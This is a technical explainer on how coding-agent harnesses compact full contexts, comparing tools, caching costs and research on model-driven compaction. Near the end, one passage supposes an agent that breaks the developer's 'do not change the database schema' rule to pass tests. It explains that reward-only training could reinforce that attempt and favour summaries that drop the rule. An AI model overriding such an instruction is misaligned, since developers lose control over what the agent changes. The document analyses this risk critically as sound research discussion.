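
A cap is risky because it cuts text by position, regardless of content. If a long test run reports its only failure at the end and the harness keeps only the beginning, the model may conclude that the tests passed. A notice that text is missing reduces this risk. The harness can also save the full output to a file and let the model read the parts it needs. Sen and colleagues included this arrangement in their tests.

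### Subagents

A subagent is a second model run with its own context. The main agent gives it part of the task, the subagent reads whatever it needs, and only its final report enters the main context. Claude Code can send subagents to explore a repository, and in experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, these subagents ran on a smaller, cheaper model than the main agent. According to the Thoughtworks primer, Roo Code and Cursor also had subagents by February 2026. CodeGrep is a specialized subagent that can read up to 24 files and passes on only a list of names.

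Subagents are more useful for keeping failed searches out of the main agent's context than for saving money. In the Django case, a subagent could have made dozens of calls looking for "oauth2" without leaving any of the results in the context of the agent that had to write the fix. For the login bug, a subagent would save little money. It would keep the 7,500 tokens of files and search results in its own context, but the main agent would still have to read `auth.ts` before editing it. If the subagent's report took 400 tokens, the main agent's context would end up 4,700 tokens smaller. Over 100 further requests on Claude Opus 5.5, the main agent would avoid resending 470,000 tokens, worth about 9 cents at the price for cached input, and the subagent's own requests would use up much of that.

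The main agent, however, has only the subagent's report. In tests by Chen and colleagues, CodeGrep's lists included 43.5 percent of the relevant files on average. OpenHands could make up for the omissions because it still had its own search tools. If the main agent treats a report as complete, it will not look for what is missing, but if it checks every claim, it has to load the files that the subagent was supposed to keep out. There is little controlled evidence on how often this matters. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) points out that three earlier comparisons of search methods, including the one by Sen and colleagues, all tested a single agent.

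Dividing edits among subagents is riskier than dividing reading. Suppose one subagent fixes the login bug by keeping the old credential valid for another minute, while a second writes a regression test that assumes the server rejects the old credential at once. Each decision is reasonable, but they contradict each other, and neither subagent has the other's reasoning in its context. The failing test would reveal this conflict, but if the two had chosen different ways of handling errors, every test might still pass. The main agent can lower the risk by settling such questions before it delegates and by keeping interdependent edits in one context.

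## Methods for shrinking a full context

A long task eventually fills the context, however carefully the harness selects what to load, and the harness then has to remove text that is already there. Each method of compaction loses something different, and many harnesses combine several methods.

### Five methods on one transcript

In a shortened transcript of the login fix, the developer's request includes the condition "do not change the database schema" and takes up 55 tokens. The model reads `auth.ts` (2,400 tokens) and `tokens.ts` (1,100), reasons about the bug (an assumed 600), explains it (800), edits `auth.ts` (400) and runs the tests, which return 1,200 tokens of output. This adds up to 6,555 tokens, not counting the system prompt, tool definitions and instruction files, which stay in place. The settings in the table are illustrative.

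| Method | Setting | What the next request still contains | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Dropping the oldest turns | Keep the latest 2,500 tokens | Explanation, edit, test output | 2,400 |
| Masking | Keep only the latest tool output, with 50-token placeholders for the others | Everything except the text of the two files | 3,155 |
| Summarization | Summary at 12 percent of the original length | The summary | 787 |
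| Removing past reasoning | Remove all of it | Everything except the reasoning | 5,955 |
| Saving to a file | Save outputs over 1,000 tokens, with 50-token pointers | Request, reasoning, explanation, edit, three file paths | 2,005 |

**Dropping the oldest turns** needs no model call and is easy to predict, but the oldest message is usually the request. In the example, the model would keep its explanation and the test output but lose the task and the condition about the schema. Deleting from the middle avoids this. Tirmazi and colleagues describe two settings in OpenAI's Assistants API, one that keeps a fixed number of recent messages and one that drops messages from the middle until the rest fit a token budget.

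**Masking** targets tool outputs because they take up the most room. *CliffCompaction* (2026) found that tool results made up 56 percent of the tokens in an agent's context on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and tool calls made up another 28 percent. The paper's method therefore drops long results and reduces each call to the tool's name, the file path and other essential arguments. It also cuts each of the model's thoughts to 300 characters, but keeps the system prompt and the task description in full. If the model needs the missing text, it can repeat the call.

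Repeating a tool call does not always return the same text. After the agent fixes `auth.ts`, reading the file returns the corrected version, and rerunning the tests doesn't show how they failed before the fix. Anthropic therefore describes clearing tool results as a method for results that the agent can fetch again.

**Summarization** frees the most room in the example. The 12 percent figure is the ratio Anthropic's simulation uses to draw the context after compaction. In Codex version 0.125.0, as Tirmazi and colleagues describe it, the harness sends the whole conversation to the model with a fixed prompt requesting a summary, which then replaces the conversation. Pi, according to Earendil's August 2026 account, keeps roughly the latest 20,000 tokens unchanged and sends the older part to be summarized in a separate request. The system prompt describes the model as a summarization assistant,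 and the message requests sections on the goal, progress and key decisions. Because the request is separate, Pi can send it to a different model.

A summary can hold information that no selection of the original text could hold in the same space. If 299 of 300 tests pass, a harness that can only keep or delete lines has to keep 299 of them to record this, while a summary can do it in a sentence. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that, for some sets of questions, selection needs more room than newly written text to reach the same accuracy, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items. The proof applies to the best possible summary, not the one a language model writes. A real summarizer also has to work before anyone knows what the next steps will require.

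**Removing past reasoning** saves little space in the example. Anthropic's *Context editing* lists it separately from clearing tool results, and the provider's server can apply either strategy before the text reaches the model. The model's explanation usually repeats the conclusion of its reasoning but may leave out the alternatives it rejected. If the model had considered keeping the old credential valid for another minute and found a security problem, that finding might exist only in the reasoning. Without it, the model could propose the same fix again.

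**Saving to a file** preserves the exact text, including outputs that no tool call could reproduce. Decode Claude's *Inside Claude Code's Compaction System*, an unofficial analysis, describes how Claude Code writes large tool results to disk and leaves a path in the context, while the most recent results stay visible. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental agent that archives old tool results and appends an index to the summary, so that the model can recall any of them by its identifier. However, a path reveals little about what the file contains. If the saved test output included a warning that mattered only later, the path alone might give the model no reason to reopen the file.

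### What the source code shows

Much of what is known about these methods in practice comes from researchers who read the harnesses' code. Rombaut's survey, *Inside the Scaffold*, covers 13 open-source coding agents as they stood by April 2026 and identifies seven ways of handling a full context. The deliberately minimal mini-SWE-agent lets the context grow and crashes when it overflows. Others, such as AutoCodeRover, prevent overflow by limiting the number of search rounds and the results shown per search.

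*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examined the July 2026 versions of eleven harnesses. Seven of them, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, have a model write a summary when the context passes a threshold. Neither survey measured how well the agents perform. Findings based on source code also go out of date quickly, and some of the designs below changed within months.

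### Claude Code's five layers

Rombaut left Claude Code out because Anthropic does not publish its source. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Claude Code*, worked from a copy of version 2.1.88 that was available online in April. In that version, the harness goes through five steps before every model call:

1. Budget reduction limits the size of each tool result and replaces an oversized one with a reference to the stored text.
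2. Snip removes older stretches of the conversation.
3. Microcompact clears individual tool results. It selects them by identifier and never inspects their content.
4. Context collapse substitutes summaries for parts of the history in the copy that goes to the model, and leaves the stored conversation unchanged.
5. Auto-compact has the model write a summary of the whole conversation.

The steps that take the least computation run first. Auto-compact runs only if the context is still above the threshold after the first four steps. According to *Context Compaction*, another unofficial analysis, the harness calculates the threshold for a 200,000-token window by subtracting 20,000 tokens and then a further buffer of 13,000, which leaves 167,000. Suppose the login work has grown to 175,000 tokens. If microcompact clears 20,000 tokens of old test output, the context falls to 155,000 and auto-compact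 doesn't run. If it can clear only 5,000, the context is still at 170,000, so auto-compact runs and the model summarizes the conversation.

The steps depend on each other in ways that are easy to get wrong. Claude Code calculates the context's size from the token count reported with the model's latest response. If snip then removes 20,000 tokens, that count still includes them, so the code separately passes the number of tokens removed to auto-compact. Otherwise, the harness could summarize a conversation that already fits.

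Liu and colleagues note that users can't easily predict how the five layers interact. Auto-compact leaves a visible summary in the transcript, but context collapse leaves no visible sign. Feature flags, which are switches in the code, control snip, context collapse and the part of microcompact that accounts for the prompt cache. The analysis therefore establishes which layers exist in the code, but not which ones ran for a particular developer.

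If the provider still rejects a request as too long, Claude Code tries context collapse and then an emergency summary that frees just enough room. It attempts the emergency summary at most once per turn. If a single enormous file refills the context right after each summary, Claude Code stops trying after a few attempts and shows an error, according to Anthropic.

Later sources give less detail. Busch and colleagues tested Claude Code version 2.1.301 in autumn 2026 and list two mechanisms, trimming tool results and summarizing the conversation near the limit. With the window set to 200,000 tokens, it compacted at about 168,000, close to the calculated threshold. Anthropic's latest guide to how Claude Code works mentions only the summary. The guide may be simplified for users, so it does not show whether all five layers are still in use.

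### Codex before and during a turn

Codex handles compaction differently depending on when it happens. A turn runs from the developer's message to the final answer. If the context is too large just before a new turn, Codex compacts it before starting the turn. It removes the initial context, such as the project instructions, from the history, then adds a fresh copy when the new turn begins.

If Codex reaches the context limit during a series of tool calls, there is no new turn in which to add the initial context, so Codex inserts it just above the developer's last message. According to Rombaut, this placement matches the model's training. He found no other agent in the survey that adjusted compaction to the structure of the conversation in this way.

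The second case is more common. *TraceLab* (2026) examines 2,676 Claude sessions and 1,589 Codex sessions and infers compactions from large, lasting drops in input length. By that measure, 92 percent of compactions in Codex and 63 percent in Claude occurred between tool calls. Almost one in five Codex sessions included at least one compaction, compared with one in 22 Claude sessions, a difference *TraceLab* attributes to Codex's shorter context. An agent that compacts halfway through a fix has to preserve its progress as well as the developer's goal. In the login example, it would need to know that it had already edited `auth.ts` but not yet run the tests.

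Barbaste and colleagues found that by July 2026, Codex could write the summary either through an ordinary model request or through a special compaction service on OpenAI's servers. Version 0.163.0, which Busch and colleagues tested in the autumn, uses the service for models that OpenAI hosts. It also keeps the most recent user messages word for word, up to a token budget. Tirmazi and colleagues do not mention keeping these messages in their description of version 0.125.0. Codex still warned users in that version that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate."

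### Fixed rules in OpenCode and SWE-agent

When pruning, OpenCode protects the newest 40,000 tokens of tool output and masks older outputs only if doing so frees more than 20,000 tokens. With 55,000 tokens of tool output, only 15,000 are unprotected, so OpenCode masks nothing. With 65,000, it masks the oldest 25,000. The login fix would never trigger this rule, since its tool outputs total less than 9,000 tokens.

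OpenCode shrinks a full context in two phases, according to Rombaut's survey: it prunes first, then summarizes. Barbaste and colleagues report that by July users had to turn on pruning themselves. Pruning was still off by default in version 1.19.3, which Busch and colleagues tested, so a developer who has not changed the setting gets only the summary.

OpenCode uses a separate compaction agent to write the summary. This agent has no tools and can run on a cheaper model. It receives the previous summary and the newer messages, with instructions to keep details that are still true and remove outdated ones. The summary has fixed headings for the objective, important details, the state of the work, the next move and relevant files. Pi also updates its previous summary in this way. In both tools, details omitted from the first summary are also missing from later ones, because the summarizer no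 longer receives the original messages.

SWE-agent, a research agent built to resolve reported software issues, can shrink its context without a summarizing model. Rombaut found seven processors, small functions that developers can combine to edit the history before each request. One of them keeps the last few observations, SWE-agent's name for tool results, and replaces the earlier ones with placeholders. Rules of this kind need little computation, and the same history always produces the same context. But they select text by position and length, so they remove an old error message that explains the bug as readily as an old directory listing.

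### Gemini CLI's check of its own summary

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, was the only agent in Rombaut's survey that checked its summary. After the model summarizes the history, the harness makes another model call, named "Probe" in the code, to look for critical information missing from the summary. For the login fix, this check could catch a summary that mentions the edit to `auth.ts` but omits the condition about the schema.

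The check adds one model call per compaction, which is little compared with the work that a missing detail can ruin. But it may miss omissions, because a model that left out a condition it rated unimportant may rate it the same way during the check. Rombaut describes the mechanism but gives no figures on how many omissions it catches.

Google has since rebuilt much of the surrounding system. In the July version that Barbaste and colleagues examined, compaction begins when the history exceeds half of the model's token limit, and it leaves the latest 30 percent unchanged. The harness can also mask tool outputs, shorten individual messages and keep a rolling summary. It stores the original history beside the shortened version and assigns each file one of four levels: full text, part of the text, a summary, or nothing. They do not mention the probe, so it is unclear whether the rebuilt system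 still includes it.

### How caching shapes the order

A harness would lose the least information by masking one old result after every step, but each change would invalidate the prompt cache from that point on. This helps explain several of the design choices above.

Limiting a tool result when it first arrives doesn't invalidate the cache, because the result is at the end of the context and hasn't been cached yet. The beginning of the context then stays unchanged if the harness sends the same shortened version in every later request. This is one reason to put budget reduction first. According to *Context Compaction*, microcompact in Claude Code has a time-based part that removes the oldest tool results after the user has been away for an hour, when the cache has usually expired.

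OpenCode's minimum of 20,000 tokens keeps it from invalidating the cache for a small reduction in context. SWE-agent's `polling` setting serves the same purpose. If SWE-agent keeps the last five observations without polling, each new observation pushes an older one out of the protected group, so the middle of the context changes at every step. With `polling` set to 10, the harness updates its placeholders only at every tenth step and otherwise just adds text at the end. The context then holds up to nine more observations than it would without polling.

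A summary replaces nearly the whole history, which invalidates most of the cache. Pi keeps the most recent turns word for word, but it can reuse only the cached system prompt and tool definitions. It therefore normally waits until a turn ends before compacting, and compacts mid-turn only after an overflow error.

Dropping the oldest turns is the simplest method, but it also invalidates the cache. Snip, which does this in Claude Code, runs second because it needs no model call. Liu and colleagues explain the full order by how much each layer disrupts the conversation, and caching accounts for only part of it.

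The cache also affects which model should write the summary. At the prices given earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 can read a 167,000-token history from its own cache for about 3 cents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much per token, but it has no cache of that conversation, so reading it would cost about 33 cents. A cheaper model saves money on input only when the harness would have lost the cache anyway, as Pi does by sending the history in a new form. A comment in Claude Code's source says that in a January 2026 experiment, 98 percent of summary requests that did not share the main conversation's cache missed the cache, and they accounted for about 0.76 percent of all Claude Code's cache writing.

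### What comes back after compaction

The new context contains the summary, the system prompt and the tool definitions, and most harnesses also retain or restore some other material. Anything else from the old context reaches the model only if the summary repeats it.

| Harness | Restored or kept word for word | Lost unless the summary repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, autumn 2026 | Main instruction files, notes from earlier sessions, up to five files, skills in use | The developer's messages, tool outputs, rules tied to particular files |
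| Codex 0.163.0 | Initial context, latest user messages | Older user messages, tool outputs, the model's findings |
| OpenCode, July 2026 | Last two user turns | All earlier turns |
| Gemini CLI, July 2026 | Latest 30 percent of the history | The earlier 70 percent |
| Pi, August 2026 | About 20,000 recent tokens, lists of files read and changed | Everything earlier |

Claude Code reloads the most. According to Anthropic's documentation, it rereads up to five files that the model has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. For files over 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path. It also restores skills that the model has used, but truncates long ones and omits the oldest if there are too many. The source analysis adds that plans and background agents reappear because the program stores their state outside the conversation.

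In the login example, all four source files are short enough to return in full, which takes 6,900 tokens. The startup material adds 7,400, excluding the list of available skills, which did not reload when Anthropic published the simulation. A summary 12 percent as long as the remaining content would add about 1,400. The new context would have roughly 15,700 tokens, only a fifth fewer than the 19,685 before compaction. Compaction is much more effective in a long session, where old outputs and discussion take up far more tokens than the material the harness restores.

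Claude Code does not automatically restore the two rules that loaded with matching files. It treats them as part of the conversation and summarizes them with everything else. Anthropic advises developers to move a rule that must persist into the project's main CLAUDE.md or to remove the restriction that limits it to certain files.

The developer's condition about the schema is in a similar position if it appears only in the first message of a long session. Claude Code, OpenCode, Gemini CLI and Pi would all depend on the summary to preserve it, and the summary could paraphrase or omit it. Codex would keep the original wording if the message fell within its budget. Mistral Vibe, Mistral's coding agent, puts earlier user messages back beside the summary so that the original goals survive. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, always protects the first three messages.

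The full text usually remains on disk after compaction. Claude Code adds summaries to its session file without deleting the earlier messages. Hermes closes the session at each compaction and opens a new one that links back to it. Its search tool can search the whole chain of sessions. Aider is an exception in Rombaut's survey, since its summary overwrites the older messages in the agent's record. Even when the full text survives, a model whose summary omits a condition has no particular reason to search for it.

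## Deciding when to compact and what to keep

When compacting, the harness or the model has to guess what the agent will need later. Halfway through the login work, it has to decide whether the source files, the failed test output and the condition about the schema are worth the tokens they use. The old test output is useless if the developer next asks for release notes, but it may be the only thing worth keeping if the developer asks why the old test failed.

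### Compaction as a game

Tirmazi and colleagues describe this difficulty as a game between two players, the Context Selection Game. The selector stands for the compaction method, and the adversary stands for whatever the agent will need later. The game has three stages:

1. The adversary fixes a set of items, such as error messages, design decisions or instructions, each with a size.
2. The selector sees the items and keeps some of them, up to a total size called the budget.
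3. A query arrives, and the selector earns a score between 0 and 1 for how well the kept items answer it.

The difficulty depends on where the query comes from. In the stochastic version, the items and the query come from a known probability distribution, and the goal is to keep the average error low. In the oblivious version, an adversary chooses the worst possible query but cannot see what the selector kept.

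Suppose an agent has 40 facts of equal size, has room to keep 10, and will later be asked about one of the 40. If every fact is equally likely to come up, any choice of 10 includes the right one a quarter of the time. If an adversary picks the question without seeing which facts were kept, always keeping the latest 10 fails every time, because the adversary can ask about an older one. Keeping 10 at random still succeeds a quarter of the time. No method can guarantee more, because the chances of keeping each of the 40 facts add up to at most 10, so at least one fact has a chance of a quarter or less. An adversary who sees the choice before asking can always win by asking about one of the 30 missing facts. Tirmazi and colleagues call such an adversary adaptive and leave the general theory of that case open.

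Each further compaction lowers the odds that a fact survives. If 30 new facts arrive and the selector again keeps 10 of 40 at random, an original fact has a one-in-sixteen chance of surviving both rounds. The theory covers a single compaction, which is the best case for the agent because later compactions can only discard more.

A summarizer can write new text as well as keep or drop items. In the Context Generation Game, the method may write any text that fits the budget. The method has two parts, a condenser that turns the items into a message and an interpreter that answers the query from that message alone. In a harness, the condenser is the request for a summary and the interpreter is a later request to the model. Computer science calls this arrangement one-way communication. Alice holds some data and sends Bob a single message, which he must use to answer a question about the data.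 Tirmazi and colleagues prove that any condenser and interpreter also work as a strategy for Alice and Bob, with the same message length and error, and that the reverse holds too. The smallest budget needed to answer a set of queries within a given error therefore equals the length of the shortest message needed to do so in one-way communication.

Selection corresponds to a restricted form of this communication, in which Alice's message can only identify a subset of the items. Suppose there are 16 possible items of four bits each, and the query asks which occurred. A written message needs 16 bits, one yes or no per item. A selector that must never make a mistake needs room for 64 bits, because it keeps the items themselves and all 16 might have occurred.

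The equivalence gives harness designers lower limits on summary size. For example, an agent might record the third-party packages a project depends on, and the developer might later ask whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known vulnerabilities. That list could name any package, so the summary has to determine the project's dependencies exactly. For *N* dependencies out of *U* possible packages, this takes at least *N* log₂(*U*/*N*) bits. With 200 dependencies and 32-bit identifiers, the minimum is about 4,870 bits, compared with 6,400 for a plain list of the identifiers.

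A real summarizer can fall far short of the theoretical best. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, a list of 15,000 web addresses that filled about 500,000 tokens. The prompt stated that all later questions would ask whether a given address was on the list. The resulting summaries held about 14,000 bits, less than one bit per address, and mostly described the kinds of address on the list, such as imitation PayPal pages. In three runs, the model got 50.5 to 55.5 percent of the questions wrong, which is no better than guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for such questions, would get about a third wrong. The model got only 2 percent wrong when the full list was still in its context. The result shows that a model can omit the information it will need from a summary even when it is told exactly what that is. However,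 few coding tasks depend on thousands of arbitrary strings, and the researchers present the result as a snapshot of one service and one kind of question.

### What coding tasks change

Coding is easier than the game in some respects. The information an agent will need is partly predictable, because an agent that has just located a bug will probably edit that file next. If 10 of the 40 facts account for 80 percent of later questions, keeping those 10 gives the right answer 80 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. Also, nobody normally chooses the next step to exploit what the summary left out, although a security tester might.

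The game requires the agent to answer from the compacted context alone, but a coding agent can also look things up again. If it has lost `auth.ts`, it can reread the file, which takes 2,400 tokens. It can easily answer the vulnerability question if the project has a file listing its dependencies. A harness should therefore value an item by how hard it is to recover as well as by how likely the agent is to need it. Source files are long but easy to recover, while the developer's condition about the schema is only a few tokens long and may exist nowhere in the project.

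That condition also differs from the game's facts because no query points to it when it is missing. No one asks the agent, just before it edits a database file, whether there was a rule about the schema, so the rule has to be in the context already, while the model is working on something else.

In the game, the timing of compaction is also given. In practice, it can be set by a fixed rule, by a model that has permission to compact, or by a model trained to do it.

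### A fixed threshold

Most harnesses compact when the context reaches a set length. This threshold is predictable, prevents overflow and doesn't rely on the model to decide when to compact. But because it depends only on length, it can trigger compaction while the agent is comparing two explanations of a bug.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, measured how often badly timed summaries do harm. They had a small Qwen model solve competition mathematics problems and summarize its work at fixed intervals, 12 times per problem, while they tracked its current answer. Summaries turned a wrong answer into a right one 1,486 times and a right answer into a wrong one 1,009 times. Accuracy rose from 38.9 percent without compaction to 41.4 percent with it. Skipping the summary whenever the current answer was already right would have raised accuracy to 52.9 percent.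 No harness could follow that rule, because it requires the answer key, but the result indicates how much accuracy could gain from better timing on this kind of problem.

### A model that may call for compaction

An alternative to triggering compaction by token count is to give the model a compaction tool. A model's output reflects what it is working on, so the model may be able to mark the end of a subtask better than a token count can. Li and colleagues found that the tool alone was not enough for the open-weight models they tested, because some called it at unhelpful moments and others hardly ever called it.

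The SelfCompact method gives the model a rubric, a short list of conditions for compacting. At regular intervals the harness appends the rubric to the context, and the model outputs "compress" or "continue". It should compress when a subtask is finished or the work is converging on an answer, and continue when it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. The model must support its decision with exact quotes from its own work. If the decision is "compress", the same model writes the summary.

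On three sets of web-search questions, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 36.6 percent without compaction, 41.5 percent with a fixed threshold and 46.4 percent with SelfCompact. Without the rubric, SelfCompact averaged 41.0 percent, so letting the model choose freely when to compact did no better than the threshold. Li and colleagues report that SelfCompact saved 30 to 70 percent per question compared with an agent that never compacts. Compared with the fixed threshold, however, it cost more for two of the three search models and slightly less for the third. None of these tests involved coding. The researchers also suggested that stronger models might not need the rubric.

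Busch and colleagues tested that suggestion with seven recent models. Their agent, CTXAgent, gives the model two tools for managing its context. With `compact_context`, the model replaces everything before a chosen point with a summary that it writes in the tool call. With `curate_context`, it replaces individual tool results with one-line notes. One paragraph in the system prompt advises compacting at the end of a substantial piece of work, and warns that every rewrite invalidates part of the prompt cache and that facts from the user and standing instructions must be kept. The harness adds a reminder after every 25 rounds of tool calls or 20,000 new tokens, but the model is free to ignore it.

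Each model worked through three sessions of 101 to 115 turns, once with the tools and once without context management. The sessions mixed programming exercises with SciCode problems, which are scientific programming tasks whose later steps build on earlier code. The table gives the average cost per session and how many of the 80 solvable SciCode steps each model passed.

| Model | Calls to compact / curate, three sessions | Cost with tools | Cost without | Steps with tools | Steps without |
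|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 / 2 | $4.80 | $8.37 | 77 | 80 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 / 17 | $5.03 | $7.30 | 71 | 72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 / 10 | $31.61 | $60.39 | 71 | 76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 / 46 | $19.46 | $19.14 | 70 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 / 0 | $4.50 | $5.37 | 65 | 73 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 / 16 | $2.71 | $2.72 | 50 | 49 |
| Muse Wonder | 0 / 38 | $17.16 | $14.35 | 53 | 56 |

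The same instruction produced very different behavior in different models. Opus usually compacted at around 70,000 tokens, when it had finished an exercise or a problem. Sonnet compacted in only one of three sessions, and Haiku and Muse Wonder never did. The savings from keeping the context small also depend on the discount for cached input. Fable's discount is much larger than Astra's, so a small context saves less with Fable. If both charged a twentieth of the normal price for cached input, the savings would be 26 percent for Astra and 17 percent for Fable.

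In harder sessions, where each repository task could take up to 100 tool calls, Opus passed 39 of 51 tasks and steps with the tools, up from 35 without them. Sol rose from 34 to 37, while Fable fell from 35 to 31. A capable model can evidently manage its own context without a rubric, but even one of the most expensive models may not do it well.

### CTXAgent against other harnesses

Busch and colleagues also ran the longer mixed sessions in other harnesses with the same models. With Opus, CTXAgent cost 34 percent less than Claude Code with a 200,000-token window and 49 percent less than Claude Code's default, which let the context grow to as many as 277,000 tokens without compacting. With Sol, CTXAgent cost 16 percent more than Codex at 200,000 tokens, because Sol compacted about eight times per session and wrote long summaries, and output tokens are expensive. In a single session of 212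 turns, CTXAgent produced five times as much output as Codex and cost $26.29, compared with $12.14 for Codex.

Compaction does not explain the whole saving with Opus. In a separate set of short chats with Opus, CTXAgent was 21 percent cheaper than Claude Code even though neither compacted anything. CTXAgent made fewer tool calls and kept a smaller context from the start. The comparison of CTXAgent with and without its context tools, where the saving with Opus was 43 percent, is better evidence for the value of the tools.

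The main comparison used three seeds per setup, each a differently assembled session. This is enough to support the cost result for Opus, because the most expensive CTXAgent session ($4.92) cost less than the cheapest Claude Code session ($7.01).

Three seeds provide much less evidence about success. On the questions that both harnesses attempted, Claude Code at 200,000 tokens and CTXAgent differed only three times, each time in Claude Code's favor (p = 0.25). That is the smallest p-value the test can produce with three disagreements. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 would take at least six, all in the same direction. The results are compatible with equal success, but a comparison this small would also miss a modest loss. Sonnet's drop of eight SciCode steps in the table needs the same caution, because Sonnet compacted in only one of its three sessions.

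The sessions also tested memory with facts to recall, values from files that the test then deleted, and standing rules such as ending every reply with a particular reference line. The harnesses lost only one of the facts and values across all sessions, so the results cannot show which harness remembers best. The harnesses followed the standing rules in every reply of the mixed sessions, but in 74 to 99 percent of replies in the harder ones. A lapse does not prove that compaction removed the rule, because a model can also ignore a rule that is still in its context.

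### A model trained to compact

Developers can train a model to manage compaction instead of relying on a prompt. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight coding model, in two stages. Before training, the model rarely used a compaction tool, even when its prompt contained rules for using it.

In the first stage, the base model learned from a stronger model's corrections. It worked on 379 real software issues while the stronger model, GPT-5.5-Codex, judged each proposed step using only the history up to that point. The judge checked whether it was a good moment to compact, whether the summary contained what the next part of the task needed, and whether the first actions after compaction followed the summary. For example, the judge could replace a search with a compaction if the model had already found the bug, or add the file to edit if the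 summary omitted it. The harness then carried out the corrected step, and the run continued from there. The base model learned to imitate 1,052 of these corrected runs, about half of which taught it to write better summaries.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more or less likely according to a reward. The model made eight attempts at each task, and each attempt received a reward of 1 if the final code passed the tests and 0 otherwise. No part of the reward directly concerned compaction. The method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In its standard form, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average for all attempts at the same task, divided by their standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The same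 advantage applies to every token the model wrote in an attempt, including the decision to compact and the summary.

The table shows the share of issues solved in full runs. The threshold methods compacted at 16,000 tokens, and the others had a 256,000-token window that no run filled.

| Method | Context | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-PolyBench Verified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No compaction | 256K | 30.4% | 19.5% |
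| Fixed threshold | 16K | 28.8% | 18.6% |
| Fixed threshold, trained summaries (CompactionRL) | 16K | 32.7% | 19.8% |
| SelfCompact's rubric | 256K | 31.7% | 20.6% |
| AutoCompact, first stage only | 256K | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| AutoCompact, both stages | 256K | 39.6% | 24.5% |

In another test, the trained model and the base model both had to compact at 16,000 tokens, but the trained model could also compact earlier. It solved more issues than the base model at each of six spending limits from $0.10 to $4.00 per task. Learned timing can therefore work alongside a threshold, which remains useful as a fallback.

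It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from compaction. Reinforcement learning accounts for 7.4 of the 9.2 points gained on SWE-bench Verified, but it also trained the model to write code. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues ran the fully trained model while ignoring its requests to compact. With compaction working normally, the model solved 19.9 percentage points more of the tasks at a limit of $0.10 per task, but only 1.9 points more at $4.00. Compaction mostly helped the model finish cheaply, and better coding probably explains most of the gain at the higher limit. Even the 1.9 points could overstate compaction's benefit, because the trained model may perform poorly when a history it tried to compact is left in place. A version trained on coding alone, with no compaction tool, would have been a useful comparison.

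In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide, before starting a subtask, that its details will be dropped from the context afterward. The model calls `branch` to start the subtask and `return` to end it with a short report, and the harness then removes the intermediate steps. A branch resembles a subagent, but it starts with the main conversation's context and can reuse its cache. With a 32,000-token context and up to ten branches, the trained agent solved 58.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified. The same model trained without branches solved 57.4 percent with ten times the context, and an agent that summarized whenever its context was full solved 55.0 percent.

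In March 2026, Cursor described its work on self-summarization for its Composer models. Li and colleagues list this work among methods that teach compaction during training, but they also cite Cursor as an example of compaction at fixed token counts. If both descriptions apply to the same system, the model learns what to include in its summaries during training but still writes them at fixed token counts.

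### Whether the model is the best judge

Busch and colleagues argue that only the model can tell when a task has just finished and which files it no longer needs. This is a good argument for letting the model propose when to compact, and Opus's results support it, but it is a weaker argument for letting the model decide everything. The model can't tell from the end of one subtask what the developer will ask for next, which the developer may already know. The harness has exact figures for the context's size, the price of cached input and the age of the cache, while CTXAgent's models were never shown a token budget. Sol's long summaries were an expensive mistake that a simple length limit might have prevented.

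Training can correct some of this if the reward measures context handling as well as task success. Sun and colleagues first rewarded their branching agent only for success. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.2 to 56.4 percent, but the share of tasks it finished within the context limit fell from 78 to 61 percent, and it strayed from the assigned subtask more often. They then added penalties for filling the main conversation, for leaving a branch's assigned subtask and for failed tool calls. The share finished within the limit rose to 96 percent, and the main conversation shrank from about 49,000 tokens to 9,000.

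AutoCompact suggests that rewarding only success can be enough after good demonstrations. During its second stage, the share of summaries that omitted important information about the task or the code fell from 3.1 to 0.2 percent, according to a keyword search with spot checks. Success depends on this information, since an agent that forgets which file it was editing will probably fail the tests.

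A reward for finishing the task teaches a model to keep a constraint in its summary only when breaking the constraint makes the task fail. Suppose two of eight attempts at the login fix pass the tests, and one of them changed the database schema against the developer's instruction. Both have an advantage of about 1.7, so training reinforces the summary that dropped the instruction as strongly as the one that kept it. An attempt that followed the instruction but failed the tests gets −0.6. If changing the schema is the easier way to pass, training may even favor summaries that omit the instruction.

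Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether their model keeps constraints when it compacts. Their harness leaves the original task text unchanged, so a constraint in the first message would survive regardless of what the model had learned. A constraint that the developer added later would survive only if the summary included it, once it was no longer among the recent messages. The judge's corrections focused on findings, the state of the code and remaining actions, and a summary could cover all of these while omitting a prohibition.

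CTXAgent's results are also inconclusive. Its prompt told the models to preserve standing instructions, so the test did not show whether they would do so unasked. The reference line was an easy rule to retain because most of the recent replies contained one. A rule like "Do not change the database schema" produces no such examples, and an agent can work for hours before the rule matters. Other studies that tested constraints directly found that compaction often loses them.

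Developers could add a training penalty for breaking constraints, much as Sun and colleagues penalized straying from a subtask. The training tasks would need to include such constraints, along with a reliable way to detect violations. For a rule about the schema, the check could compare the database definition before and after the run. "Ask me before you add a dependency" is harder to check, because the check would also have to determine whether the agent asked.

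## What compaction does to task success

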